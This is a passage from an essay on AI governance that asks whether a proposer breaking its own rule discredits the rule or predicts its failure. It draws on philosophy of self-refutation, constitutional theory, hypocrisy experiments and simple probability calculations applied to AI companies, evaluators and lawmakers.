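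A repeat check would be fairly easy to add. MLCommons already owns the questions, so AVERI could let it regrade a random fifth of the answers, the same share that the engineering colleges rechecked in Gujarat. MLCommons could also include some answers whose correct grades it already knew, without telling AVERI which ones. Someone other than Google could sign the record of what ran in the enclave.

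## If a proposer breaks its own rule, is the proposal wrong?

Inferring that a claim is false because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer, because the evidence comes from patients and laboratories. Governments, AI companies and evaluators have all broken rules that they wrote or promoted. The same objection applies when their critics treat this as a reason to reject the rules, as they often do.

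The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lost nearly a year of its chair's text messages, but that is no argument against making financial firms keep theirs. If anything, it shows how easily such records disappear. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, sums up the traditional view of a tu quoque reply as a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument. The SEC could have become consistent either by protecting its own messages, as it has tried to do, or by letting firms lose theirs, and the request for coherence doesn't determine which it should choose.

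### What a breach can reveal

A proposer's breach of its own rule is sometimes evidence about the proposal itself. Usually, though, it is good advice to suppress the instinctive response to accusations of duplicity and concentrate on the real issues, as an article in Scientific American recommends. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, agrees that the textbook tu quoque argument is a fallacy, but adds that hypocrisy can cast doubt on a speaker's sincerity or competence, or suggest that a proposal is impracticable.

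A breach may show that a rule is more burdensome to follow than its proposer admitted. When the Soviet Union began to agree to the intrusive arms inspections that the United States had demanded, American agencies objected to having inspectors near their own secret sites. Any state with military secrets would face the same burden. The objections were not evidence about whether inspections would catch cheats, so the sensible response was to reconsider whether the benefit justified the greater burden.

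A breach may also show that nobody can follow the rule. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying that it had no robust way to evaluate an ability that would trigger its safeguards against misalignment. If so, even a sincere company couldn't apply the rule reliably until someone developed a test. A rule that nobody can follow is a more serious problem than a burdensome one, but a single failure seldom proves that a rule is impossible to follow. NASA's unfinished checks on one high-impact AI use are poor evidence that the checks are impossible, since the Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance details for 90 such uses.

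The most damaging possibility is that the proposer doesn't believe in the risk it describes. Suppose a company warns that terrorists could use stolen model weights to make a biological weapon and asks for a law requiring strict security, but keeps its own weights on an ordinary office server. Better security would protect the company even if no rival did the same, so its neglect is hard to explain if it believes the warning.

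Leaving its weights exposed is evidence that a company doesn't believe its own warning, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a sincere company would be to do the same. Suppose an observer is 75% sure that the company believes its warning, and thinks that 10% of companies that believed it would leave their weights exposed, compared with 60% of those that didn't. The chance that the company is sincere then falls to (0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.60), or about 33%.

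Now suppose the company secures its weights but won't stop frontier training unless its rivals do. Perhaps 95% of insincere companies would refuse to stop alone, but so would 80% of sincere ones, for fear of being overtaken. The same calculation gives a 72% chance that the company is sincere, so the observer learns very little. Neglecting an easy precaution that would help the company anyway is much better evidence of insincerity than refusing a large sacrifice.

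A company's warning can be true even if the company is insincere. Its sincerity matters only as far as people were relying on its word. Outsiders can ignore what its managers believe if it has published tests they can repeat, but not if the decisive evidence is secret.

### Breaking a rule and refuting a statement

The theologian John Frame gives the example of someone who says he hates beans and then gorges himself on them. Observers may well say he has refuted himself, but the statement "I hate beans" is not self-refuting. In 1964, J. L. Mackie analysed statements that do refute themselves, and Brandon (1982) explains Mackie's account in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*.

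Mackie considered phrases that make a new statement when put in front of an old one, such as "Ann shouts that" or "John knows that". Call the phrase *d*, the old statement *p* and the new one *dp*. Let N be the statement that *dp* is true for no *p*. When *d* is "Ann shouts that", N is "Ann shouts nothing". If Ann shouts N, she has shouted something, so N is false. In general, if *d*N is true, then N is false.

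Mackie called Ann's mistake pragmatic self-refutation, because the problem is how she presents the statement. If she stopped shouting and wrote it down, the statement could be true.

Knowledge creates a worse problem, because nobody can know something false. If John knew that he knew nothing, it would have to be true, because he knew it, and also false, because he knew something. John may know nothing, but he can't know that, however he words it. This is called absolute self-refutation. Another example is "there are no truths", which, if true, would itself be a truth.

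Operational self-refutation depends on what people commit themselves to by asserting anything. Someone who seriously asserts a statement is committed to believing it, so nobody can coherently assert "I believe nothing". But that statement may still be true of a person in a deep coma. Brandon points out that such a statement need not be false just because the person it describes can't assert it.

A proposer who breaks its own rule usually hasn't shown that the rule is wrong. If a librarian shouts "No shouting in the library", the rule is still sensible, and the librarian can follow it next time by speaking quietly. The shouting would only prove the librarian wrong if the words were a false claim, such as "I'm not shouting".

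Brandon also shows how easily people conclude too much from such arguments. The philosopher John Finnis argued that anyone who asserts anything must accept that truth is worth pursuing. Brandon replies that the speaker only has to care about the truth of at least one statement, while Finnis's argument requires caring about the truth of all of them. Critics of AI proposals can make the same mistake. A campaigner who demands that developers publish their safety incidents must value some transparency, but that doesn't commit her to publishing her own medical records.

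A rule can't be false like a statement can, so the closest it can come to absolute self-refutation is to be impossible to obey. Suppose a law required anyone who evaluates AI models or other evaluators to be checked first by an approved evaluator. Nobody could become the first approved evaluator, even if everyone involved were honest and well funded. Lawmakers could fix the law by naming the first evaluator themselves. *Hoisted by Their Own Petards* includes a shorter example, the rule that all rules have exceptions. If that rule is correct, it must have an exception too, which would be a rule with no exceptions.

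Some proposals undermine the case for themselves without being wrong. Bardon, in *Performative Transcendental Arguments*, calls a statement self-stultifying when nobody could rationally defend it even if it were true. His example is "I never have good reason for the statements I make". An AI company would come close to this if it told people never to trust AI companies' unverified claims and offered only its own unverified claims as evidence. The advice might be good, but people would need to hear the argument for it from someone else.

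### The magazine that rates magazines

Some rules can be obeyed but seem to require their own rejection. Adam Elga discusses one in "How to Disagree about How to Disagree", a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's *Disagreement* (2010). Suppose you think it will rain tomorrow, while a friend whose judgement you respect has the same evidence and thinks it won't. On a conciliatory view, this disagreement should make you less confident, and so should one about any other subject.

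One such subject is the conciliatory view itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, who rejects a strong version of it, notes that some of his equally well-informed friends accept it and some don't. Anyone who holds the view and respects its critics must therefore become less confident in it.

Elga argues that this makes an unrestricted conciliatory view incoherent, and compares the view to a magazine that rates other magazines as well as appliances. Suppose the editors of *Consumer Reports* tell readers to buy only toaster X. They also call their own magazine worthless and tell readers to follow *Smart Shopper*, whose editors recommend buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice, because it amounts to buying only X and only Y.

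Elga then applies this to an inductive method, which is a rule for what to believe after any course of experience:

1. Under method M, anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow should adopt belief state X.
2. Under method N, the same person should adopt belief state Y, and nobody can be in both states.
3. Under method M, anyone who sees lightning should switch to method N.

Someone who follows M and sees lightning and then a rainbow must adopt both X and Y, so M is inconsistent. A view about disagreement is part of a person's inductive method, so if the view sometimes calls for its own rejection, the whole method does too. A view that calls for only partial doubt about itself has the same problem, because a person who half trusts a rival method should already be responding to evidence somewhat differently.

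Elga's solution is to be conciliatory about many subjects but not about disagreement. He admits that this looks arbitrary, and imagines a picky reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can answer that they had no choice, because they can't present their advice on toasters as good and also tell readers that contrary advice is better. Elga thinks every fundamental rule must be dogmatic about its own correctness in this way. By "fundamental" he means that no other rule governs or evaluates its application.

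He adapted the magazine example from David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). Lewis wanted to choose the most accurate inductive method, but nobody can estimate a method's accuracy without already using one. Lewis wrote that if every consumer magazine ranked the consumer magazines, you would have to know which one to read before you could use its ranking to choose. He called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. If a method isn't immodest, nobody can keep trusting it, because following it would mean switching to a rival.

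Lewis didn't think that immodesty was enough to earn trust. A crystal-gazer who asks her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing is reliable may well see the answer "yes". He also gave a mathematical example, using a family of methods that differ only in their caution, λ. Suppose there are *k* kinds of thing, and *n* of the *s* things seen so far belong to one of them. The estimated chance that the next thing belongs to that kind is

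(*n* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

Suppose a bag contains red and blue marbles, and the first one drawn is red. With λ = 2, the chance that the next is red is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 67%. With λ = 0, it is 1/1, or certainty after a single marble. Lewis calculated that on evidence like this, only the reckless method with λ = 0 recommends itself. Critics disputed his equations and argued that every method in the family recommends itself, which would make self-endorsement even less informative. If an AI company finds its safety framework adequate by the framework's own standards, that is weak evidence for the framework, because crystal-gazing could pass the same test.

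### In defence of modest rules

David Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, takes Elga's argument seriously but thinks it applies to far too much. If a doctor makes a confident diagnosis, then learns that she is badly short of sleep and that many well-rested colleagues disagree, she should clearly become less confident. But any general principle that requires this could also apply to someone who worked out the principle while exhausted, so it would be open to the same charge of inconsistency.

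Elga can answer that each such principle must exempt itself. Christensen finds this unsatisfying because it demands absolute certainty about a difficult piece of philosophy. A person who exempts the principle must believe either that they are unusually reliable on this one subject or that they are the lucky one among many able philosophers who disagree.

He also shows that the contradiction depends on an extra assumption, that doubts about a rule should change how far you follow it. Suppose you are 90% confident in a theory and a conciliatory rule lowers this to 52%. You then discover that respected philosophers reject the rule, and you begin to doubt it. Without that assumption, you could stay at 52% and obey the rule perfectly while doubting it.

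Christensen accepts something close to that assumption, since ignoring one's doubts would be odd. He answers that good ideals can conflict. People should take evidence of their own mistakes seriously, and they should keep their beliefs in line with what they think the evidence supports. Occasionally they can't fully do both, but that doesn't make either ideal wrong. Littlejohn (2020), in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, also concludes that conciliatory views survive the objection.

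The drawback of Christensen's answer is that no simple formula will always identify the most rational belief. That seems acceptable, because a modest person should be suspicious of certainty about a disputed theory.

### Do institutions need the same exemption?

Elga's argument does not justify exempting an institution from its own rule. The editors of *Consumer Reports* had to prefer their own advice to contrary advice, but they could still admit that the office toaster was dangerous. Similarly, an agency that requires developers to report AI incidents must think its requirement is right, but it can consistently report its own incidents too.

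Few institutional rules are fundamental in Elga's sense. Courts interpret them and legislatures amend them, so lawmakers can provide for a rule's replacement without contradicting themselves. For example, they could require developers to report incidents within 72 hours until an agency sets a different deadline, which would then replace the 72-hour one.

When laws conflict, a court can decide what happens next, but a person with an incoherent inductive method has no such court. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* describes an American food and drug law that seemed both to let inspectors enter a factory without the owner's consent and to let the owner keep them out by refusing consent. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court held that this apparent inconsistency had denied factory owners enough notice of what was a crime.

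The comparison fits better where nobody has authority over the rule, but Anthropic wrote its promise to pause, interpreted it and could amend it. A promise to pause at a threshold unless the company first changes its policy is coherent, but it offers very little protection. Elga worried about contradiction, whereas the danger for a voluntary policy is that it can be too easy to revise.

A company can avoid this without claiming to be certain that its policy is correct. It could say openly that its threshold may be wrong, let an outside body revise it, and give up the power to revise it alone. This is a practical version of Christensen's modesty. It is easier for an institution than for one person, because in an institution the people who doubt a policy can be different from those with the power to change it.

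### When an exemption is justified

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every relevantly similar case. In one of his examples, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. If B thinks he ought to have A jailed for not paying, he must accept that C ought to have B jailed too, unless he can point to a relevant difference between the cases, and the fact that he is B doesn't count as one.

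A proposer that wants an exemption from its own rule should be able to say how its case differs without naming itself, and should accept the same exemption for everyone else who fits the description. The difference must also be relevant to the rule's purpose. Otherwise the proposer could write a general description that fits only itself, such as "any nonprofit founded in March that publishes reports on AI accidents".

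Size thresholds pass this test for some duties. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with high revenue, and revenue affects whether a company can afford to write and maintain a detailed safety framework. But revenue has little bearing on how dangerous a company's models are. California's law mostly reflects this difference, since it requires even small frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

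The computing threshold for frontier models tracks danger more directly. But if better training methods produced equally capable models with less computing power, two equally dangerous models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Exempting the smaller training run would then no longer be justified, and lawmakers would need to move the threshold or measure capabilities instead.

**National security exemptions** usually rest on a real difference, because publishing the details of a military system can help an enemy. That justifies withholding a public report, but not skipping the test the report would have described. The White House memo exempts intelligence agencies even from testing high-impact AI and training its operators. Secrecy can't explain an exemption that broad, although the exemption would do less harm if classified rules already required the same precautions.

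Hare's demand is even stricter between countries, because a government that claims an exemption must accept the same exemption for its rivals. Managed access to chemical sites meets this demand, since every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. The American law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection does not meet it, because challenge inspections would be voluntary if every head of government had that power.

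Models without safeguards are a good case for a narrow exemption. A developer can consistently argue that companies should release only models that refuse dangerous requests, while its own safety researchers keep a helpful-only version to measure how much the model could help a bioterrorist. The research task and the secure setting justify the exemption, so it covers a researcher running these tests but not an engineer who finds refusals inconvenient. Two companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey made roughly this distinction.

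The same reason applies to outside evaluators who do the same work. A developer that refused them access just because they were outsiders would be relying on "But I'm B" again. Weaker security would be a relevant difference, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the concern is reasonable. The developer could address it by having the evaluators run their tests at the developer's offices.

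## Does surviving self-application predict that a proposal will last?

A proposer breaking its own rule seldom shows that the rule is wrong, but it might be a sign that the rule won't last. Several political theorists have given reasons to expect this, though their reasons support the coverage and symmetry tests better than the compliance test. Researchers don't seem to have tested this prediction directly by following many rules over many years and comparing those whose proposers obeyed them with the rest. How much a pass or a failure should count probably depends on how burdensome the rule is for its proposer.

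### Lawmakers under their own laws

In February 1788 a New York newspaper printed *The Federalist 57*, an essay defending the proposed US Constitution that historians generally attribute to James Madison. Critics had warned that members of the House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. Madison listed several reasons they wouldn't, including that every law they passed would apply fully to "themselves and their friends".

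Madison thought subjecting lawmakers to their own laws would restrain them from oppressive measures, because they would share the people's interests. He didn't claim that it would make them draft laws more carefully. A lawmaker who must pay a tax has a reason to keep it bearable, but having to pay it won't help her notice an ambiguous clause. If Madison was right, laws that bind their makers should last longer because fewer people will oppose them.

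The argument works only where legislators share the burden of the laws they pass. Nearly everyone pays taxes, but few legislators train frontier models, so New York's legislators could have set a very short reporting deadline without having to meet it themselves.

Madison also asked what would stop the House from exempting itself from laws. He answered that it would mainly be the vigilance of the American people. That vigilance lapsed for more than half a century, while Congress remained exempt from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. The act is still in force even though it failed the coverage test for decades.

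### Designing for knaves

The philosopher David Hume had already defended a harsher principle in *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Anyone designing a government, he wrote, should assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Hume found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He explained that people behave worse in groups because their own party will approve of whatever serves it. Majority voting adds to the problem, since a nine-member board with five members who vote selfishly acts just as it would if all nine did.

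Hume's main example shows how easy it is to misapply the maxim. The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have taken over the Crown's powers, and Hume thought Cicero or Tacitus would have expected it to. It held back because the Crown had many well-paid offices to give to individual members. Anyone who looked only at the formal powers would have wrongly predicted a collapse. The symmetry test therefore has to include informal incentives, such as an AI evaluator's hope of a job with the developer.

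The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave the symmetry test its modern form in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. They ask analysts to assume that officials have the same motives as everyone else. An analyst who assumes that companies are selfish and regulators are selfless can't tell whether the regulators do better because of their rules or because of that assumption. *Behavioral symmetry* (Tilley, Brennan and Munger, 2025) quotes the broadcaster Alistair Cooke's version, that politicians are "no different than the rest of us".

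Brennan and Buchanan compare a constitution to a building contract. A customer may choose a builder she trusts and still have a lawyer write the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists for the case in which the builder turns out to be one. Their argument therefore doesn't require them to believe that everyone is a knave.

They also argue that planning for average behaviour underestimates the harm. Suppose half of all monopolists maximize profit by cutting production to raise prices, while the other half produce as much as a competitive market would. On their assumptions, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in production. If a greedy monopolist falls 10 units short, the loss is 10² = 100. A public-spirited one causes no loss, so the average loss is 50. But a planner who assumed that every monopolist fell short by the average of 5 units would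 expect a loss of only 5² = 25.

The same reasoning applies to AI auditors if one very lenient audit does more harm than several slightly lenient ones. That seems likely, since a single missed danger could be catastrophic.

Brennan and Buchanan acknowledge that rules designed to restrain knaves also restrain good officials. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards, which would have prevented a hostile department from abusing that power but also prevented a competent one from updating the rules.

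One argument about durability is that goodwill can unravel. For example, a person who values a dollar for someone else as much as ten cents for herself will cooperate only if about 90% of the people she deals with do the same. A voluntary limit that depends on nearly every developer's goodwill could collapse after a few developers defect, even if most developers are sincere.

Boettke and Leeson (2004), in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, turn these ideas into a test of robustness. A robust system works tolerably well in the "hard case", where people are selfish or ignorant, as well as in the "easy case" of ideal conditions. They insist on checking for both problems. A reformer who worries only about corrupt auditors, for example, may overlook honest ones who don't understand the model they are auditing.

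However, Boettke and Leeson test how well a system performs, which may have little to do with how long it lasts. They argue that socialism fails even with well-meaning planners, because without market prices they can't work out the best use of resources. Even if they are right, poor performance took about six decades to end Soviet central planning.

The result also depends on who chooses the hard case. *Robust Political Economy and the Question of Motivations* (2011) uses Boettke and Leeson's own method to dispute what they count as the best case for socialism and the worst case for liberalism. An AI company could similarly test its proposal against a careless regulator but not against one that wants to please the company.

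### What self-application could do for a rule

Self-application could help a rule survive by teaching its proposer about the rule's defects. The hypothetical institute with the 72-hour rule would soon have discovered that nobody knew when the 72 hours began. Anthropic may learn from its 14-day wait which research such a rule needs to cover. The proposer has to follow the rule, though it can do so in private, and then act on what it learns. After members of Congress became subject to labour laws, they mostly left those laws unchanged, so either the laws had few serious defects or the experience taught members little.

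Self-application could also give the proposer less reason to write a bad rule. This is Madison's mechanism, and it can work before anyone complies, as long as the proposer expects to be covered by the rule. But the same expectation gives the proposer a reason to make the rule weak. A company that may have to pay the fines in a bill it proposes will probably prefer small ones. The bill may then stay in force for decades without being robust, because it has little effect.

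Proposers can persuade others that they are sincere by following their own rules, if the sacrifice is visible and insincere proposers would not have made it. This signal should matter most while they are trying to get a rule adopted. Once a rule becomes law, courts will apply it whether or not anyone trusts the company that proposed it. A voluntary limit needs the signal for longer, because rivals can stop cooperating whenever they lose trust.

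### Why a pass may mean little

Proposers can choose rules that are easy for them to follow. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses almost nothing by asking for a law that requires one.

Some rules may benefit the company that asks for them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite press coverage of Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony as an example of calls to license language models. They suggest that licensing might protect established companies from competition. A company as large as OpenAI could get a licence much more easily than a start-up, so its willingness to apply for one would be weak evidence that licensing is a good idea. The rule might still last, because a powerful company would have a reason to defend it.

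A rule can also work for its author but not for others. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which it can afford because donors support it. If METR proposed this as a rule for every evaluator, it would easily pass the compliance test, but Apollo, which charges fees, might have to close or find donors.

Other rules are worthwhile but hard on everyone. The United States demanded intrusive inspections, then retreated once Soviet inspectors might come to American sites, and the weaker version became the treaty. In that case, the proposer's reluctance did predict what happened to the rule. But American clean air and drinking water laws have lasted for about half a century, even though public facilities break them slightly more often than private ones. This is only a partial counterexample, because most of the public facilities belong to local governments, which didn't write the laws.

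### How audiences react

The best evidence for the costly signal comes from experiments about climate researchers. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys of about 3,000 Americans, described in Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants read an invented story about a researcher who advised people to save energy. They were randomly assigned different versions, and the researcher used little energy in some and a lot in others.

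Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, asked whether the effect extended to public policy. They recruited 3,646 people for a new survey. In each story, a leading researcher gave a talk recommending one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his energy use at home, he described either a modest home with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

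In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) told 2,362 people about a woman who recommended a renewable energy programme. She was either an expert or a neighbour, and her lifestyle was unsustainable, somewhat sustainable or highly sustainable.

All three papers measured credibility on a scale from −1 to +1. The last column uses scales from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Credibility if conduct fits the advice | Credibility if it doesn't | Effect of the mismatch on support or interest |
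|---|---|---|---|
| Attari and colleagues, 2016 | 0.55 | 0.00 | Not applicable |
| Attari and colleagues, 2019 | 0.51 | 0.07 | Support about 0.2 points lower for five of the six policies |
| Sparkman and Attari, expert | 0.56 | 0.18 | Interest falls from 3.08 to 2.57 |
| Sparkman and Attari, neighbour | 0.59 | 0.31 | Interest falls from 3.05 to 2.87 |

Sparkman and Attari's figures compare the somewhat sustainable woman with the unsustainable one. For the expert, the two differ in credibility by about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

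In the 2019 survey, the researcher's conduct moved his credibility by 22% of the scale, but support for most policies by only about 5%. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the credibility gap was almost guaranteed, because one of the six questions used to score credibility asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice.

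Participants who found the researcher credible were far more likely to support his policy. Of the 81 people who gave him the highest credibility scores, 69 supported a carbon tax, compared with 4 of the 34 who gave him the lowest. But people who already dislike a carbon tax may distrust anyone who recommends one. The 0.2-point drop is a better estimate of what his conduct changed, because the experimenters assigned that conduct at random.

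Audiences don't seem to judge a breach by how much harm it does. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that participants in the earlier research cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about flying, although flying is a much larger part of a typical researcher's footprint. Exemplary conduct also earned no extra credit in Sparkman and Attari's experiment. The highly sustainable expert scored 0.57 for credibility, almost the same as the somewhat sustainable one, and may have persuaded slightly fewer people. If audiences treat companies similarly, which is uncertain, Anthropic might earn about as much trust by waiting 14 days as by waiting 60.

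A proposer who breaches their own proposal can also regain credibility. In another experiment by Attari and colleagues, 1,772 participants judged researchers, some of whom had once used a lot of energy but had since cut back. Participants found these reformed researchers about as credible as the researchers with small footprints in the 2016 study, even when the reform was only partial.

Research on hypocrisy helps explain these reactions. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2017. In the first, 619 people read about characters who condemned wrongdoing, such as cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned it, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. Condemnation was more convincing than a direct claim to behave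 well.

Jordan and colleagues concluded that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their virtue. Participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music and condemned it than of someone who downloaded it and falsely denied it. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted sometimes doing it, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. Admitting to a different offence didn't help, apparently because it left the false signal in place.

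On this account, an AI company that asks for a strict law and openly admits it can't yet meet the standard should lose little trust. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, a set of six studies with 3,545 participants, gives a reason to doubt this. It found that people can be judged more harshly for a flexible moral stance that matches their behaviour, such as saying that lying is sometimes acceptable, than for hypocrisy. If voters and journalists react the same way, a company gains more from promising always to pause than from promising to pause under certain conditions. It is also more likely to break the absolute promise, so the promises that attract the most trust may be among the least likely to last.

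These experiments measure whether people accept advice or support a policy just after reading a story. None tracked whether a rule survived. Attari and colleagues did not test how long their effects last or whether support in a survey leads to political action, and they cite research showing that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. The participants also judged invented individuals, while an AI law has to survive years of lobbying by real companies.

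### How much should a pass or a failure count?

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 proposals become rules and 400 of them are still in force and effective ten years later. A reader who knows nothing yet about the proposer could reasonably estimate a 40% chance that a rule will last.

Now suppose the proposer complied with 70% of the rules that lasted and 50% of those that didn't. The proposer then complied with 280 rules that lasted and 300 that didn't, so the chance that a rule lasts if its proposer complied is 280 / (280 + 300), or 48%. If the proposer didn't comply, the chance is 120 / (120 + 300), or 29%.

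The table adds a rule that is cheap for its proposer and one that is costly:

| Cost to the proposer | Proposers that comply, among lasting rules | Proposers that comply, among other rules | Chance of lasting after a pass | Chance of lasting after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% |
| Moderate | 70% | 50% | 48% | 29% |
| Costly | 30% | 10% | 67% | 34% |

When a rule is easy to follow, almost every proposer complies, so a pass barely changes the estimate and a failure is more informative. Most proposers fail a burdensome rule whether or not it will last, so a failure means little, but a pass is good evidence that the rule will last. These patterns depend on the invented rates. Someone who thought that proposers comply equally often with doomed rules and lasting ones should ignore whether a proposer passes.

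**Selective reporting** can distort this evidence. With the moderate rates, proposers fail to comply with 42% of the rules. Suppose the public hears about 80% of the failures but only 10% of the passes, because kept promises are less newsworthy. Then 85% of the cases people hear about are failures, and proposers look about twice as unreliable as they are.

This doesn't change what a particular failure means, provided that journalists are equally likely to report it whether or not the rule lasts. But a failure is a better story after the rule has collapsed. Suppose people hear about 90% of the failures behind rules that collapsed, and only 30% of those behind rules that lasted. Then 12% of the failures they know of involve a lasting rule, compared with 29% of all failures, so failure seems to predict collapse much more strongly than it does.

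Critics can also keep searching until they find a failure. If a company makes ten separate promises and has a 90% chance of keeping each one, the chance that it breaks at least one is 65%. Critics could then truthfully say that most companies this reliable had broken their own rules.

Critics are biased observers too. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, a 2023 psychology paper, proposes that people mostly accuse others of hypocrisy when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. If so, an AI rule's opponents will do much of the reporting on its proposer's failures, while the proposer advertises the successes. A reader can partly correct for both biases by asking how many promises someone checked before publishing the result. The study of public power plants and water utilities is less prone to these biases than a collection of scandals, because it covered nearly every relevant facility.

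### Asking whether anyone can comply

Guha and colleagues offer a rival test that doesn't depend on who proposes an AI rule. They ask whether complying with the rule is feasible, and whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. A rule is technically feasible if experts agree on a method for carrying it out, and institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop and implement it.

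Watermarking shows how the tests can differ. Many proposals would require AI companies to put a hidden mark in the text, images or other material their models produce. A company that marked all its own output would pass the compliance test. But Guha and colleagues noted in 2024 that experts dispute whether anyone can mark text reliably. If the marks don't work, the rule will have little effect, even if its proposer follows it faithfully.

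Their test also catches rules aimed at the wrong target. Some lawmakers wanted to restrict language models after researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students plan a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia, so restricting the models might not have reduced the danger much. That comparison is too old to show what current models add to information that is already available, but the question still matters. Self-application can't answer it, because a company could fully comply with a useless rule.

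The feasibility test would have been less helpful with Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company could have stopped a training run whenever it liked, without new technology or a government agency. It said it dropped the promise because of competition. Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out political feasibility, such as whether Congress could pass a law, and call this an important caveat. A proposer's behaviour can help in judging political feasibility, because a company that won't accept a limit itself will probably lobby against it later.

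Feasibility is probably the better guide to whether a rule will have any effect, and self-application is probably the better guide to whether the people it binds will keep tolerating it. The results of the two tests can also change in opposite directions. In an earlier draft, Guha and colleagues wrote that no government agency was well placed to audit AI. Three years later, there is more expertise outside government, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A rule that is infeasible today may therefore only need a later deadline. But willingness can decline as the stakes rise, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's promise to pause.
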